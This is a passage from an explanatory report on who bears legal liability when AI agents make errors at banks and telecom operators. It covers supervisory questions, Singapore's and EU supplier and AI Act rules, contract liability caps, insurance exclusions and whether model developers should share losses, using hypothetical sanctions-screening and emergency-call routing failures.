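- how the bank monitors and approves their actions, and whether people still take part in key decisions
- whether the bank can trace and audit what an agent decided
- how the bank would shut an agent down

Supervisors asked mainly about cybersecurity, including whether banks used agents to find and respond to attacks and whether they used Chinese-developed technology. The supervisors were still gathering information and had not told banks what to do, so their questions aren't evidence of a new standard for compliance agents.

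Still, a bank would benefit from answering these questions for its compliance agents too. In the sanctions example, the audit question is the hardest. If the bank kept only the agent's conclusion that the dates differed, it couldn't show whether the agent misread the customer's file, the sanctions list or neither. It also couldn't find other customers affected by the same mistake, and OFAC faulted Bank of America for this kind of narrow search.

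European supervisors were more concerned with recovery from a serious failure. They were asking euro zone banks to map their use of AI, including at outside suppliers, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Significant gaps remained at some firms, according to one source. The UK authorities planned to work with banks on recovery without new requirements.

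### Singapore's guidelines and the EU's supplier rules

Singapore's guidelines on AI risk management include agents, whereas the United States left them out. The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued the guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they take effect a year later. They are separate from the voluntary SAFR framework.

MAS's November 2025 consultation draft covered generative AI and AI agents at all financial institutions. It would make the board and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk. Institutions would have to keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. Controls such as testing, human oversight, monitoring and supplier checks would depend on that rating.

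MAS considers whether an institution follows its guidelines when assessing the institution's risk, although the guidelines aren't law and a bank can't be prosecuted merely for departing from them. If the sanctions agent belonged to a Singapore bank, MAS could ask who owned it, how the bank had rated it and who had approved the last change. A US bank may get the same questions, but it has less written guidance on what makes a good answer.

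In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed banks' technology suppliers since January 2025. A bank that buys a technology service remains fully responsible for its legal duties. The contract must set service levels, require the supplier to help during an incident and give the bank the right to end the agreement. For services that support critical or important functions, the bank also needs the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and a plan for moving to another one.

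These requirements can be hard to meet when an agent comes through a chain of suppliers. A bank might buy the agent from a software company, which rents the model from a developer, which runs it on a cloud provider's computers. The bank may negotiate good audit rights with the software company and still be unable to inspect the model. DORA requires the bank to consider the risks of subcontracting, but doesn't guarantee that a large developer will agree to the bank's terms.

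EU authorities can also oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist developer of language models. The overseers can inspect a supplier, recommend changes, and impose daily penalties if it refuses to provide information or be inspected. These penalties don't compensate a bank for its losses, so the oversight supplements the bank's responsibility and doesn't transfer it to the supplier.

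### A wrong setting that cuts emergency calls

Suppose a telecom operator's agent moves calls away from a failing gateway. It redirects ordinary calls correctly but leaves out the separate route for emergency calls. Sixty emergency calls fail over the next two hours.

| Party | Its part in the error | What it could face |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Approved the change | Discipline by the operator |
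| Network manager | Let the agent change call routes | Dismissal, and in some countries personal liability |
| Operator | Put the agent into service | A regulator's fine and claims from customers |
| Software supplier | Tested the agent only on ordinary calls | A contract claim, usually up to a fixed limit |
| Model developer | Released an update that made the agent skip a step | Probably no telecom penalty, perhaps a claim from the supplier |

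The operator's duty is much stricter for emergency calls than for ordinary service. Customers who lose ordinary service may get a refund under their contracts, but an operator doesn't normally promise that its network will never fail. EU telecom law requires voice providers to take all necessary measures to keep emergency services reachable without interruption. US rules require mobile operators to transmit all emergency calls, even from phones without a subscription. Both duties apply whether a person or an agent changed the network's settings.

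In earlier cases, regulators pursued the telecom operator when a contractor made the mistake. In August 2023 a contractor's technician accidentally disabled part of AT&T's emergency-call network during a test, and more than 400 calls failed in just over an hour. AT&T paid $950,000 to settle the FCC's investigation. In Australia, Nokia's engineers carried out the 2025 Optus firewall upgrade, but the communications regulator took Optus to court.

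The FCC has sometimes penalized a supplier as well. In April 2014 a coding error at Intrado, which routed emergency calls for several phone companies, blocked more than 6,600 calls across seven US states. CenturyLink paid $16 million, Verizon $3.4 million and Intrado $1.4 million, about 7% of the total. The penalties also covered failures to notify call centers, so they don't measure each company's share of the blame for the coding error. Intrado was subject to the FCC's rules because it provided an emergency-call service, but a developer of general-purpose language models probably wouldn't be.

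In the EU, a manager's responsibility depends partly on NIS2, which also counts accidental failures as incidents. An operator's management body must approve and oversee the measures that protect the network, and national law must allow members of that body to be held liable. An engineer who approved one bad change is less likely to be held liable than a director who let an agent alter emergency routes without adequate testing.

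### Whether the EU AI Act covers a repair agent

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure. Public telecom networks count as digital infrastructure, so a repair agent's status depends on whether it is a safety component. The EU has postponed the start of these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

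The Act's introduction describes safety components narrowly, as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people's health and safety but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. One example is a system that controls the fire alarms in a data center. An agent that restores traffic helps the network do its ordinary job, so on this reading it isn't a safety component.

The Act's own definition is broader and includes any component whose failure endangers people's health or safety. An agent that can disable emergency calls seems to fit. The supplier could reply that many ordinary network programs could also disable emergency calls if they failed, and that the EU can't have meant to regulate all of them as safety components.

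An agent that only tilts antennas is probably outside the category. One that manages emergency-call routes, or detects and repairs their failure, has a much stronger link to safety and might well be covered. A read-only agent might also be exempt, because the Act excludes some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task. Until regulators or courts settle the question, an operator could reduce its legal risk by denying the agent access to emergency routes, which would also be sensible for engineering reasons.

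If the agent is high-risk, the Act divides the duties between the provider and the operator. The provider, usually the software supplier, must manage risks, test accuracy and design the agent so that people can oversee it. The operator must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent and keep logs for at least six months. An operator that substantially modifies the agent can also take on the provider's duties. Connecting a general-purpose agent to live routers could count as such a modification if it changes the agent's intended purpose, so the contract should state the purpose the supplier intended.

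The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not money-laundering or sanctions review as such. A bank that uses one agent for both lending and compliance would have to consider each use separately.

### What contracts and insurance leave out

A bank or operator that pays for an agent's error may try to recover the money from the agent's supplier, but standard terms for AI software make this difficult. Suppliers usually warn that outputs may be wrong, make the customer responsible for checking them, and exclude liability for lost profits and other indirect losses. They also cap their total liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Many developers promise to defend customers against copyright claims, but that promise does not cover a missed sanctions match.

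Suppose a bank pays $300,000 a year for its sanctions agent, and an error costs it $5 million:

| Loss | Amount | Recoverable under the contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's fine | $3.0 million | No, excluded |
| Review of past payments | $1.2 million | Yes, up to the cap |
| Lost business | $0.8 million | No, excluded |

The bank could claim $1.2 million without the cap, but the cap reduces this to $300,000, or 6% of its loss. The bank would also have to show that the supplier broke the contract, and an error the supplier had warned about may not count as a breach. The bank has no contract with the model developer unless it buys the model directly.

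Large customers can negotiate better terms, such as a higher cap for certain failures or notice before a model changes. Small banks have less bargaining power. A bank's own conduct can also weaken its claim against a vendor. Bank of America learned in March 2022 that its vendor's directory contained blocked banks, but payments through such banks continued into 2025. A vendor facing a claim for the later payments could reply that the bank already knew about the problem.

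Insurance covers only part of the loss from an agent's error. Cyber policies typically cover attacks, but may cover accidental system failures only as an extra or after a waiting period of several hours. Professional liability policies cover claims by customers, but often exclude fines and any problems the company knew about before buying the policy. In many places, the law also prevents insurers from paying certain penalties.

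Some insurers have begun to exclude AI by name. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Other insurers sell dedicated cover for AI that performs worse than expected. They need a tested failure rate to price this cover, but few banks or operators have one for their agents. A company that keeps good incident records may therefore get cheaper insurance and have better evidence for a claim.

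### Should developers share the liability?

The case for always holding the bank or operator responsible is that it controls how the agent is used. It chooses the task, the permissions and the checks, and can switch the agent off. A developer may not know that its model is reviewing sanctions alerts. If the bank could always blame the developer, it would have less reason to test the agent or give reviewers enough time.

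Holding a single company responsible is also easier for the people harmed. Someone whose emergency call failed shouldn't have to work out whether the operator, the agent's supplier, the model developer or the cloud provider was at fault. Bank of America accepted this principle for its own failures when it said "we are responsible for getting it right", as quoted in KSAT's *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (2026).

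The argument for sharing is that some defects are only the developer's to fix. Suppose a model update makes agents misread dates at 50 banks, and each bank loses $400,000. The total loss is $20 million. The developer could have prevented it with $5 million of extra testing, but no single bank would spend that much to avoid a $400,000 loss. If the banks bear the whole cost, the developer's only incentive is its reputation. If the developer had to pay at least a quarter of the losses, the testing would pay for itself:

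25% × $20 million = $5 million

The share would be hard to set in practice, because the developer might have warned customers not to use the model for unsupervised date matching, or one bank might have skipped a test that the other 49 ran. Developers facing large and unpredictable claims could raise their prices or refuse to serve banks. The fines that Bank of America and AT&T paid also punished failures of supervision, which a developer couldn't have prevented.

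EU law already partly provides for shared responsibility when an error causes physical harm. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured because an emergency call failed may be able to claim from the maker of the defective agent, or from the developer of a defective model inside it, without proving negligence. The person still has to show that the defect caused the injury, though courts can ease the burden of proof in technically complex cases. The directive doesn't help a bank recover a fine, because it compensates only individuals, and not for purely financial losses. The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025.

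It is probably best for the bank or operator to answer first to regulators and customers, with a right to recover losses from a supplier or developer that caused the error. The bank or operator then still has a reason to supervise the agent, and developers have a reason to test updates. The right to recover is of little use without proof of what changed. The bank or operator therefore needs the evidence trace, the exact model version and the developer's records of the update. It should secure access to all three before signing the contract, since it will have much less bargaining power after an error.
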